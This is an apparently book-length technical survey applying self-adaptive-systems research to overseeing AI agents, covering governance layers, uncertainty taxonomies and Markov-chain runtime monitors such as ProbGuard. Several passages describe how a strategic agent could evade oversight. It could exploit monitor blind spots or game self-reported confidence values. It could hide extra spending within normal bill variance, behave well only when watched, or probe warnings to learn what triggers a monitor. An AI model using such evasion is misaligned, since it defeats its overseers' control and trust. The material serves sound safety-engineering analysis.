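An overseer that asks an agent whether the agent's own plan is safe gets no independent judgement. Asking a second copy of the same model may not help much either, because the two copies can share errors. The premise about decision logic therefore partly concerns how much of a feedback loop to leave to one model.

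*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, 2026), published in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's repository in June, compares two designs. In the embedded design, a language model does the analysis and planning in a MAPE-K loop, while conventional code does the monitoring, execution and record-keeping. The model receives one prompt to judge whether the system needs to adapt and another to list actions. In the agentic design, the model runs the whole loop and decides which tools to use and when. The tools let it read the system's status, metrics and history, and carry out or skip an adaptation. In both designs, a separate check discards actions that would break the system's constraints.

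The language model in this study manages a conventional network, much as the agent manages the server pool. Kara and colleagues cite a rarer case by Vázquez and colleagues in which the language model is the managed component. It writes explanations, and a managing system adjusts its prompts according to the user's state of mind.

The first test system, DeltaIoT, is a network of wireless sensors. The manager sets transmission power and divides traffic among routes to save energy without losing too many data packets. In the second, Malware Infection, the manager cuts and restores links to contain an infection while keeping the network well connected. The researchers used three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3. Gemma could not call tools, so they tested it only in the embedded design. They compared the models with expert-written rules, random actions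 and no adaptation, and ran each configuration ten times.

No approach was best on both objectives in either system. In DeltaIoT, the Qwen agent lost 6.5% of packets, compared with 11.4% under the expert rules, but used about 12% more energy. The embedded designs used more energy than random actions in DeltaIoT but lost fewer packets. In Malware Infection, both agents kept about 90% of nodes healthy, compared with 81% under the expert rules, but the Qwen agent did so at a lower network density, 0.80 instead of 0.89. The models needed no expert-written rules, although the embedded design used examples from expert runs to show the correct format.

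Responsiveness differed much more. The table gives the median time for a decision and the share of proposed actions that the check rejected.

| | Expert rules | Embedded model | Agentic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | About 2 milliseconds | 1–9 seconds | 11–45 seconds |
| Rejected actions, Qwen on DeltaIoT | 0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Rejected actions, Ministral on DeltaIoT | 0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
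| Rejected actions, Qwen on Malware Infection | 0% | 43.5% | 90.0% |
| Rejected actions, Ministral on Malware Infection | 0% | 61.8% | 86.3% |

Even the slowest times were acceptable for these two networks. Those times would also be acceptable for an overseer that reviews a daily bill, but not for one that must approve each of an agent's commands without slowing the agent down.

The study gives less evidence on stability and transparency. The abstract names both as points of comparison, but the researchers measured neither directly and acknowledge that their metrics may not capture stability or how easy a decision is to interpret. The agentic design used a less predictable number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) because the model chose how many tools to call, but this does not show that the network itself was less stable.

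The embedded design is arguably transparent because it separates deciding whether the system needs to adapt from planning how, so engineers can inspect or replace either step on its own. In the agentic design, the model mixes these steps together. The commentary it writes as it works may help people follow its decisions, but that commentary is the model's own account of itself.

Most of the rejected actions broke simple limits, for example by raising transmission power above its maximum or nearly isolating a node. Agents did worse than embedded models in three of the four comparisons. Kara and colleagues suggest that an agent loses track of the limits as its record of tool calls grows, whereas an embedded model receives them in every prompt. Most of today's agents run on much larger models, which may break such limits far less often. The separate check protected both networks even when the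 model was wrong nine times out of ten. It could do so because engineers had written down the limits in advance and the model could act only through a few tools, unlike an agent with a command line.

### Two governance layers for agents

Two groups have built such checks into a layer between an agent and its tools. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, an agent that controls a robot can request only actions listed in a catalogue. Each entry lists the permissions the action needs, its risk and whether the robot can undo it. The layer checks whether the agent may use that action in the current setting, then allows, modifies or denies the specific request, or refers it to a person. For example, it might let a robot pick up an object near people but reduce the force of its grip. The rules and the checking program are outside the agent, which is meant to satisfy the premises about knowledge and decision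 logic.

For the premise about controls, the paper gives a proof that no request can bypass the layer. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the layer, so it shows that the design is consistent, but not that a real robot can't receive commands another way. The researchers also examined 240,000 of the layer's decision records and found no action without approval, but those records might not include a command that reached the robot without going through the layer.

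The evaluation used a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. In half of the 1,000 trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised. In the rest, a problem such as excessive force or a person coming too close arose during an authorised action. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules. Two other filters, which the researchers modelled on earlier systems, did equally well because they used the same checks.

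The larger difference came after an action had begun. The two filters did not monitor execution, so they detected no problems during it, while the full layer detected 61.3%. The share of problems after which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% with the filters to 22.2% with the full layer. However, the detection rate mostly reflects the detection probability the researchers set for the simulated monitor, which averages 60% across the four settings. The trials therefore test how the parts of the layer work together, but provide little evidence of how well a real monitor would recognise danger.

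The paper also considers repeated checks. If a monitor has probability s of detecting a violation at each check, and the checks are independent, then

probability of detection within k checks = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If each check has a 60% chance of detecting a lasting violation (s = 0.6), three checks would detect about 94% of them. Repeating checks helps when misses are random, but not when the monitor has a blind spot. The simulated monitor responded to people nearby only in the setting for spaces shared with people, and it detected only 24.8% of cases with people nearby overall. More checks in the other settings would not have helped. The simulation injected violations at random, but a strategic agent that knew of a blind spot could commit all its violations there.

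The speed of the checks does carry over to other agents that use simple rules. The two checks before an action took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases, although messages between programs on a real robot would add perhaps 100 to 500 microseconds. An overseer that fast can check every command, which would be impractical if each check took a language model several seconds.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) applies a similar separation to agents that work with files, commands and online services. The model proposes a tool call, and a separate program allows it, denies it or asks for confirmation. The program first applies fixed safety rules, then restrictions for the current task, then the owner's more general rules, so a broad permission cannot override a specific ban. Tool calls from extensions and sub-agents go through the same check. The program also records each decision before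 the tool runs and the outcome afterwards.

The design assumes that the host application and operating system are trustworthy. It treats the model as unreliable, for example because a malicious web page might mislead it, but not as malicious. After a refusal, the program tells the model not to try the same thing by other means. This may prevent wasted attempts, but it relies on the agent's cooperation when an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to look for another route. The program also checks the next attempt, which is a stronger protection, but it has to recognise the forbidden action in its new form. That is difficult if the agent can write and run its own scripts.

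Jin and colleagues illustrate Agentao with three case studies and acknowledge that they did no quantitative evaluation. The cases therefore show how owners could use the design, but not how often it makes the right decision. Two of them also show how the sensor premise can fail even when the other separations hold.

In the first, an agent answers customers' support requests. An example rule lets the agent send a reply only if its request to do so includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. The rule is outside the agent, which cannot change it. But the model supplies the confidence value, so in practice the model decides whether to send the reply. An overconfident model would pass the check too often, and a strategic one could pass whenever it wanted after finding a value that works.

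In another case, an agent writes a daily digest without anyone present. It ends with a line giving the file's name and item count, which a scheduling program reads to check whether the run succeeded. If the program checks only the line's format, a digest with three items can pass even if the line gives the count as twelve. The program could instead open the file and count the items itself. For customer replies, the owner could replace the confidence value with facts from other records, such as whether the customer's order exists and whether the reply promises a refund.

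## What counts as uncertainty at runtime

Even an overseer whose sensors, controls and records the agent can't reach has to make decisions with incomplete knowledge. It may not know the true response time, the next hour's traffic or how the agent will behave tomorrow. Weyns's 2020 textbook defines uncertainty as "any deviation of deterministic knowledge that may reduce the confidence of adaptation decisions" based on that knowledge. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) adopts the same definition.

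This definition makes uncertainty relative to a decision. *Uncertainties in the Modeling of Self-adaptive Systems* (Perez-Palacin and Mirandola, 2014) uses a broader one that counts any departure from complete and exact knowledge of a system. Suppose a sensor in the server pool reads 900 milliseconds and may be wrong by 5. The possible error is uncertainty in the broader sense but hardly in Weyns's, because 895 and 905 are both well above the limit of 750. The same error matters when the reading is 748, because the true value could be on either side of the limit. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng, 2012) has a definition that fits this case well, in which a system is uncertain when it cannot know which of two or more alternative states is true.

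### Five dimensions

Mahdavi-Hezavehi, Avgeriou and Weyns (2017), in *A Classification Framework of Uncertainty in Architecture-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, drew on 51 earlier studies to classify uncertainty along five dimensions. The source of an uncertainty is its cause, such as an imperfect sensor, and the location is the part of the system where it arises. The time of appearance is when it begins, either during development or in operation. The level is how far the managing system is from certainty. The nature is either chance variation or lack of knowledge.

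The framework places uncertainty in six locations: the managing system's models, its adaptation functions, its goals, the environment, resources and the managed system. Cámara, Troya and colleagues reproduce its list of 23 sources in *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). Seven are in the adaptation functions, including sensing and fault diagnosis, while the managed system has a single entry for its complexity and changes. One entry may be enough for servers that engineers can inspect, but if the managed system is an AI agent, much of what the overseer does not know would fall under that entry. The entry closest to strategic conduct is listed under the environment. It covers systems whose parts have several owners with conflicting goals, who may not share information properly.

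Perez-Palacin and Mirandola use "location" for a place within a model. A model can omit a whole kind of thing, connect the things it includes in the wrong way, or contain a wrong number. An overseer's model of the agent might leave out other teams' budgets, treat two tools as independent when they share a password, or understate how often a command fails. A better estimate would correct the failure rate but would not add the missing budgets. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) complains in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* that the connections between the field's taxonomies are unclear, and the two meanings of "location" are a good example.

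Ramirez and colleagues group 26 terms for uncertainty by the phase in which it appears, with 8 in requirements, 8 in design and 10 in operation. One of their examples is a car whose cruise control must switch off and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance. The requirements do not specify whether the system that keeps the car in its lane should also switch off. If engineers never settle this, the gap carries over into the design and then into the running car. The list is uneven, since it puts "doubt" and "risk" alongside concrete causes such as sensor failure. But it is a useful reminder that much of the uncertainty in a running system originates in its requirements or design.

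For the level of uncertainty, Perez-Palacin and Mirandola adapt a scale of five orders:

| Order | Situation of the managing system |
|---|---|
| 0 | It has the knowledge it needs |
| 1 | It lacks some knowledge and can identify the gap |
| 2 | It lacks some knowledge and has no sign of the gap |
| 3 | It also has no process for discovering the gap |
| 4 | It is uncertain about the orders of uncertainty themselves |

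They advise engineers to avoid the third and fourth orders, and to keep any second-order uncertainty temporary. The managing system can compare what its model predicts with what its monitors measure, because a mismatch is a sign of an error in the model. It can also run several different models and look for disagreements among them. These checks take time, so a system may run them only periodically. A managing system that runs them once a day could use a faulty model for most of a day before finding the error.

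### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Most of the field recognises two natures of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the thing under study, while epistemic uncertainty is the decision-maker's lack of knowledge. Esfahani and Malek (2013) trace the two terms to the Latin for a gambler and the Greek for knowledge in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Software Systems*.

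A single figure can involve both chance and lack of knowledge. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola describe a video application that chooses among outside streaming providers. They use a 209-day log of a real server, which was reachable 99.29% of the time, to stand in for one provider. Whether the provider will be reachable this evening is partly chance, which the application can represent as a probability of 0.9929. There is also uncertainty from lack of knowledge, because the log may no longer describe the provider. The provider's engineers may since have fixed the bugs behind the outages, or moved to other projects and let the service decline.

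The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A supervisor can allow for chance variation by averaging its readings or keeping spare capacity, and it can often, though not always, reduce a lack of knowledge by investigating. Esfahani and Malek point out that nobody can know today who will win the next Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, even though the winner is not chosen at random. They therefore treat whether anyone can reduce an uncertainty as separate from whether it comes from chance or a lack of knowledge.

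Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a source of uncertainty reflects variability or lack of knowledge. Esfahani and Malek attribute three of their nine sources to variability: noise, the future values of changing quantities, and the context in which the software runs. They attribute the other six, including human behaviour, to lack of knowledge. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola put the running context under lack of knowledge and treat noise and human behaviour as mixtures of the two. Their table lists future values under lack of knowledge, although their text describes them as random. Both pairs accept that the classification can depend on the point of view. For example, a program that learns from limited data makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge, but those mistakes may seem random to its user.

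### What researchers in the field believe

*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-stage survey of researchers, with 54 participants in the first stage and 51 in the second. In the first stage, 25 people defined uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, 11 as unpredictable situations, 7 as a property of the environment, and 4 as a deviation from expected behaviour.

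Participants also disagreed about whether uncertainty is the only reason for self-adaptation. Sixteen agreed that without uncertainty there would be no need for self-adaptive systems, and 34 disagreed. (The paper's percentages, 37% and 63%, do not match these counts.) Four people named variability, the most common other reason. Hezavehi and colleagues respond that variability consists of changes that engineers anticipated, which do not necessarily require self-adaptation. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how people define these terms.

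In the second stage, 51 participants gave their views on whether self-adaptive systems can deal only with changes that someone anticipated. Fifteen agreed that they can. Nine of them argued that a system cannot monitor a change nobody anticipated, and six that it cannot handle a change it was not built for. The other 36, or 71%, thought that systems could cope with at least some unanticipated change. Of these 36, 23 suggested how, most often through learning, and six said it depended on the kind and extent of the change. The remaining seven held this view in principle, and one of them added that the field had not fully reached this goal.

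These figures measure opinion, not how systems responded when tested with unanticipated changes. The team recruited researchers on self-adaptation through conferences, a mailing list and personal invitations, and these participants had reasons to be optimistic about their own field. The 71% also includes people who were saying what such systems ought to do.

Survey participants disagreed about when a system is aware of an unexpected change. Five thought it is aware once it observes the symptoms, while six required it to identify the cause. If an AI agent's spending suddenly doubles, the overseer has enough reason to pause the agent but does not know enough to choose a remedy. The methods that participants suggested for noticing change all rely on unusual measurements or a person's report. Most of these methods would not detect a change in an agent that behaves normally whenever the overseer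 measures its behaviour.

### Six unknowns in the server pool

Suppose that six things are uncertain for the overseer of the agent that maintains the server pool:

- The response-time sensor gives slightly different readings when nothing has changed.
- A news story may bring a surge of readers.
- The command for renting a server sometimes fails.
- The owner has told the agent to "keep costs reasonable".
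- The company that supplies the language model may replace it with a new version without notice.
- The agent may behave differently when it expects someone to check its work.

The table classifies these using the six locations of Mahdavi-Hezavehi and colleagues and the orders of Perez-Palacin and Mirandola.

| Unknown | Location | Nature | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | Adaptation functions | Chance, with some lack of knowledge if nobody has measured the error | First |
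| Traffic surge | Environment | Mostly chance | First |
| Failing tool | Resources | Chance if it fails at a steady rate; lack of knowledge if it has an undiagnosed fault | First |
| Ambiguous instruction | Goals | Lack of knowledge | First or second |
| Silent model update | Managed system | Lack of knowledge | Second |
| Conduct that depends on being watched | Managed system | Disputed | Second or third |

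The ambiguous instruction is the only one of these uncertainties that arises before the agent starts work. It is also the easiest to resolve, because the agent or the overseer can ask the owner for a figure. It becomes a second-order uncertainty if the owner and the agent both think the instruction is clear but understand it differently.

A silent update is a second-order uncertainty until something reveals it. The overseer might notice that the agent has begun to use different commands for the same repair, or it might run a fixed set of test tasks every day and compare the answers. Both checks work only if the change affects what the overseer measures. If an agent behaves differently when it is watched, the difference might not show up at all. An overseer that relies only on observation the agent expects may have no process for discovering that difference, which would make it a third-order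 uncertainty.

### Where strategic conduct belongs

There is an argument that strategic conduct is neither chance variation nor lack of knowledge:

1. Chance variation follows a fixed distribution, which a supervisor can estimate and then rely on.
2. A strategic component has no fixed distribution, because its probability of breaking a rule depends on the supervision it expects.
3. Lack of knowledge concerns a fact that stays the same while the supervisor investigates it.
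4. Observing a strategic component can change its conduct, which is what the supervisor wants to know about.
5. Strategic conduct therefore fits neither nature.

The opening premise is too strong. Traffic on a news site also has no fixed distribution, because it varies with the hour and the season, yet Esfahani and Malek class such changes as variability. However, cutting back the overseer's checks does not make readers visit more often. The premise can therefore be weakened to require only that the distribution does not depend on the supervision policy. Strategic conduct still does not meet this requirement.

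It is not unusual for observation to disturb what it measures. Ramirez and colleagues mention the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, and monitoring software can slow down a server. Engineers can run the server with light and heavy monitoring, measure the slowdown and correct for it. This correction may fail with an agent that recognises the lightly monitored run as a test. The signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra make this a reasonable concern.

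The premise about observation also has a limit, because observation can change an agent's conduct only if the agent detects or expects it, so a recording it has no reason to suspect leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the agent suspects that someone is always recording, it has a reason to behave well all the time. That would suit the owner but tell the overseer little about the agent's goals.

A more serious objection is that the overseer only lacks ordinary facts about the agent, such as its type and payoffs. In Bayesian games, which model interacting decision-makers who are uncertain about one another's type, a type might be cooperative or hostile, and payoffs are how much each decision-maker values each outcome. If the overseer knew the agent's type, its payoffs and what it believed about the checks, it could in principle predict the agent's conduct under any policy, at least as a set of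 probabilities. The conduct changes with the policy, but the rule that connects them can stay the same while the overseer investigates it. On this view, the overseer's uncertainty would fit what Cámara and colleagues call behaviour uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about how a system or its environment behaves, which they class as epistemic.

As a point about classification, the objection is convincing. It does not show that the usual remedy for a lack of knowledge, which is to collect more data, will work. Suppose the overseer starts with a 5% probability that the agent is hostile, and then openly watches 1,000 commands without finding a violation. Assume that a cooperative agent never breaks a rule. If a hostile agent would break a rule in one command out of 100, watched or not, the probability of such a clean record would be

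0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

and the probability that the agent is hostile would fall from 5% to about 2 in a million. If a hostile agent breaks rules only when it expects nobody to watch, both types produce the same clean record. The probability then stays at 5%, and watching another million commands in the same way would not change it.

This result fits Esfahani and Malek's distinction between the nature of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced. Uncertainty about strategic conduct is a lack of knowledge that open observation cannot reduce but other evidence might. The overseer could keep records that the agent does not expect, or researchers could vary what they tell the agent about who will read its log. Such evidence is harder to obtain than more readings from a noisy sensor, and it becomes less reliable if the agent learns how it is collected.

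Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, add a third nature of uncertainty, "ontological", which comes from incomplete models. An overseer faces this uncertainty if its model of the agent includes no variable for supervision. Adding the variable makes the model more complete, but the overseer still has to find out how the agent responds to each policy.

Treating dependence on supervision as a separate property is therefore more useful than treating it as a third nature of uncertainty. For any unknown, engineers can ask whether changing the supervision policy would alter it. A policy change would not alter a traffic surge or the meaning of "reasonable" costs, but it might alter how often the agent breaks a rule. If it does, the stable-response assumption fails.

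### When uncertainties combine

Taxonomies usually present uncertainties one at a time, but two that are harmless separately can cause a wrong decision together. *Addressing the Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Software-intensive Systems* (Cámara, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) shows this on Znn.com, the imaginary news site. The sensor that measures response time is slightly inaccurate, and the managing system's model rounds each reading to one of a few values.

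Suppose the managing system adapts whenever the response time is at least 40 milliseconds, and its model rounds response times to the nearest 20. The true response time is 28 milliseconds, but the sensor reads 31. Neither the sensor error nor the rounding would trigger an adaptation alone, because 31 is below 40 and 28 rounds down to 20. Together they do, because 31 rounds up to 40, and the managing system adds a server at unnecessary cost.

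The two errors together can also hide a real problem. If the model rounds to the nearest 30, a true response time of 46 milliseconds becomes 60 and correctly triggers a change. If the 46 is misread as 44, it would still trigger a change without rounding. But with both errors, the 44 is rounded down to 30 and the managing system does nothing.

Cámara and colleagues measured the combined effect with a probabilistic model of the site. In each of four versions, they added up over 20 units of time the difference between the true response time and the value the managing system used.

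| Uncertainty in the model | Accumulated error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Rounding only | 217 |
| Sensor error only | 380 |
| Both | 584 |

The researchers conclude that different uncertainties can compound. The total with both sources of error is about one and a half times the total with sensor error alone, but it is slightly less than 597, the sum of the separate errors. The two sources therefore did not amplify each other overall in this experiment. Their interaction matters near the limit, where a small extra error can reverse a decision, but it is hard to tell from a total over the whole run how often that happened.

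The paper also describes a hospital robot with an overly simple map and an imprecise battery estimate. The map may cause a collision, and recovering from it uses energy. With an accurate battery reading, the robot could make a new plan and still arrive, but if it overestimates its remaining energy, it may choose a route it cannot finish.

An AI agent can face similar combinations. Suppose the owner tells the agent to rent "as many servers as it takes" to bring response times down. If the rental command is reliable, the agent rents one server, sees the site speed up and stops. Now suppose the command sometimes reports a failure even though the supplier has started a server. If the instruction were clearly to rent one server and report any error, the owner would pay for one server they didn't expect. With the vague instruction, the agent may keep repeating the command, and each attempt may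 add another server to the bill before the first has finished starting.

Chance variation can also help a strategic agent hide extra spending. Suppose the daily bill normally varies by about €20 around its average. An agent could spend an extra €20 on days when the bill would otherwise be low without triggering an alarm for unusually expensive days. If it did this on half of all days, the average bill would rise by €10. Over 100 days, chance variation would move the average by only about €2, so an overseer that knew the normal average and tracked it over that period would probably detect the extra spending.

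## Models of the agent kept at runtime

A runtime model is a description of the managed system or its surroundings that the managing system keeps up to date during operation and uses to make decisions. An overseer that knows an agent's average daily bill and watches for a rise is using a very small model of the agent. Research on self-adaptive software offers richer ones, such as Rainbow's graph of clients and server groups, which holds the latest measurements for each.

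### A two-way link with the running system

Unlike an ordinary design diagram, a runtime model is linked to the running software in both directions. Researchers call this link a causal connection. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) calls the connection descriptive when changes in the system update the model, and prescriptive when changes in the model alter the system. If a machine in the server pool crashes, monitoring removes it from the model. If the planner adds a machine to the model, execution rents a real one. Analysis and planning can therefore work entirely on the model. Building the connection takes a lot of work, according to *mRUBiS* (2018), which provides a simulated online marketplace so that researchers can experiment without building the connection themselves.

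The prescriptive direction is limited because, as *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (2018) points out, a change in the model carries over to the software but not to the environment, which the managing system does not control. For example, doubling the number of readers in the model does not bring more readers to the site.

Although an AI agent is the managed system, much of what the overseer most wants to change about it behaves like part of the environment. If the overseer lowers the spending cap in its runtime model of the agent, a gateway can enforce the new cap. But the model may also contain the probability that the agent breaks a configuration file, and lowering that number does not make the agent more careful.

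The overseer repeatedly observes what the agent does, updates its model, checks how likely a violation now is, and decides whether to let the agent continue. Cheng and colleagues see an advantage in checking during operation, because many things that were open during development have definite values by then. For example, an overseer that knows the agent is halfway through a repair on one server needs to consider only what could follow from that point.

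### Calculating the risk of an outage

A Markov chain describes a system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the overseer's model of the agent that maintains the server pool has four states: normal work, a risky edit (a change to a file that the live site depends on), finished, and outage. A task ends when it reaches finished or outage. The table gives the probability of each transition.

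| From | To normal work | To risky edit | To finished | To outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Risky edit | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let n be the probability that the task eventually ends in an outage if the agent is now doing normal work, and r the same probability if it is now making a risky edit. Each depends on where the next step leads:

n = 0.6n + 0.1r

r = 0.7n + 0.1

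The equation for n simplifies to n = r/4. Putting this into the equation for r gives r = 0.175r + 0.1, so r = 0.1/0.825. The probability of an outage is therefore about 12.1% from a risky edit and 3.0% from normal work.

The 12.1% is higher than the 10% chance that the current edit causes an outage because the agent may return to normal work and make another risky edit later. The 3.0% is the average number of risky edits in a task that starts in normal work, 0.303, multiplied by the 10% chance that each one causes an outage.

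Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a stated property is to hold in a probabilistic model. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this for much larger models, and can also compute the probability that an event occurs within a time limit. In this chain, the probability of an outage within three steps, starting from normal work, is 1.6%, about half the probability that an outage eventually occurs.

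*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same mathematics to an agent's successes. It uses a single chain to derive the probability that the agent succeeds within a given number of steps, at least once in several attempts, or in every attempt. Benchmarks usually report these probabilities separately. The formulas for several attempts assume independence, which may be wrong if the attempts share a prompt or a hard task.

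### Updating the estimate

The 10% figure is an estimate, and the overseer can represent its uncertainty about that figure with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities. Beta(1,9) has a mean of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and carries about as much weight as ten earlier edits, one of which caused an outage. If the agent then makes ten risky edits and three cause outages, the overseer adds 3 to the first number and 7 to the second, which gives Beta(4,16), with a mean of 4/20 = 0.2.

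The probabilities of the steps from a risky edit must still add up to 1. If the extra 0.1 comes from the finishing step, which falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the equation for r becomes

r = 0.7n + 0.2

and the probability of an outage rises to 24.2% from a risky edit and 6.1% from normal work. Both have doubled. With the other steps held constant, each is a fixed multiple of q, the probability that a risky edit causes an outage: r = q/0.825 and n = q/3.3.

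Engineers can work out such formulas before the system goes into service. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) does this for a robot that helps people dress. During operation, the robot only has to put new estimates into the formulas instead of running a model checker.

Suppose the overseer pauses the agent whenever the risk from normal work is above 5%. It would have let the agent continue at 3.0% and would now pause it at 6.1%. But ten edits are not much evidence. The 95% interval for the new estimate of 0.2 is about 0.06 to 0.40. If the probabilities of the agent's other two steps from a risky edit grow or shrink in proportion, the risk from normal work could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. Pausing the agent may be sensible, but the data do not establish that the risk is above 5%.

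The order of the outages also matters if the agent's conduct is changing. The dressing robot gives recent observations more weight, with this formula for a transition probability:

estimate = c/(c + k) × prior estimate + k/(c + k) × weighted frequency

Here k is the number of observations and c sets the influence of the prior estimate. With c = 10, k = 10 and equal weights, the formula gives 0.2, the same as before. If each edit instead counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the estimate is 0.32 when the three outages came in the last three edits and 0.11 when they came in the first three.

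### Learning the chain from recorded runs

The probabilities of a real agent's actions are not known in advance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, for the ASE software engineering conference in October 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to intervene before a violation. Rule-based monitors usually intervene only when the agent is about to break a rule or has already broken it.

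The method begins with predicate abstraction, which reduces a detailed situation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For example, one household rule is that the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Their answers give at most eight possible states. Engineers rule out impossible states and impossible steps between states, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. The abstraction took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car.

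The program then counts how often each state follows another. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off switched it on in 31 of 184 steps, or 16.85%. To avoid treating rare steps as impossible, the program adds one to the count of every step that the engineers allow. If an agent has left a state 30 times and there are three possible next states, a step it has never taken gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

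While the agent works, the monitor finds the current state and the probability of remaining safe from there. It intervenes if

probability of remaining safe < threshold

so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. In the original server-pool chain, this probability is 0.970 during normal work and 0.879 during a risky edit. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore trigger an intervention at every risky edit and none during normal work.

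The monitor can halt the agent or re-prompt it by adding a warning to its instructions. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the evidence for the predicted violation, and the agent decides how to respond. Because the chain does not change during operation, the program can calculate the probabilities for all states in advance. Looking one up takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states, so a monitor of this kind could check every step of an agent that takes seconds to think.

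### Warnings and false alarms in driving

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on Apollo, self-driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. These tests show how well the prediction works, but Apollo contains no language model, so they don't show how well the method suits language-model agents.

Some traffic laws have deadlines. For example, a car must start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A Markov chain does not record how long the car has been waiting, so the model includes a countdown. Each tick is part of the state, and the chain reaches a violation if the countdown runs out.

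The researchers learned the chains from 30 recorded runs of each of seven scenarios. For each scenario, they measured how far ahead of a violation the warning came on average. They also checked for false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios.

| Threshold | False alarms | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s |
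| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s |

The monitor warned before every violation at all three thresholds. At 0.7, it also warned on every safe run, so a warning did not help to tell safe runs from dangerous ones. Only the 0.3 threshold looks practical, but in three of the seven scenarios its warnings came, on average, less than a second before the violation. The check itself takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning that comes 0.01 seconds ahead is useless.

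*ProbGuard* also compares the monitor with REDriver, an earlier system that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard did at its 0.3 setting in three scenarios and later in two. The claim that ProbGuard warns earlier therefore depends on the settings compared.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds, and partly to error in the learned chains. If the chains' estimates were accurate, most runs that fell below 0.5 would end in a violation. Three-quarters of safe runs fell below it, so at least 43% of all runs would have to end in a violation. That rate is conceivable in the researchers' tests of the warnings, which used scenarios from a program that generates traffic violations, but not in ordinary driving.

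### Halting or warning a household agent

In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model now well behind current ones, controlled a simulated robot. The researchers again recorded 30 runs per task to learn the chains. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the fall in unsafe runs divided by the fall in completed tasks.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided per completion lost |
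|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 1.1 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 1.1 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 0.9 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.8 |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 2.3 |

Halting at 0.9 almost eliminated unsafe runs, but mainly by preventing the agent from finishing its tasks, and this measure counts a run as safe even if the agent does nothing. If no run was both unsafe and complete, about 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task.

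Re-prompting reduced task completion far less for each unsafe run it avoided, but about one run in seven was still unsafe. It works only if the agent acts on the warning. The warning may help a cooperative agent correct a mistake, but a strategic agent could use it to learn which states trigger the monitor.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. They cite the re-prompting result, a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour. But they gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each claim rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

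### What the statistical guarantee omits

ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee that, given enough recorded runs, the probability calculated from the learned chain will be within a chosen distance of the true one, at a chosen level of confidence. Wang and colleagues work out the number of runs needed to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is too coarse to reliably distinguish a risk of 3.0% from one of 12.1% in the server pool.

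The household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to meet this standard, and the driving chains between 185 and 1,016 under a weaker version of the guarantee. The experiments used only 30, so the guarantee does not cover the chains tested. The researchers kept the number small to see whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. Having so few runs matters most for rare events. If 3.0% of the server agent's tasks end in an outage, there is a 40% chance that 30 recorded tasks include no outage.

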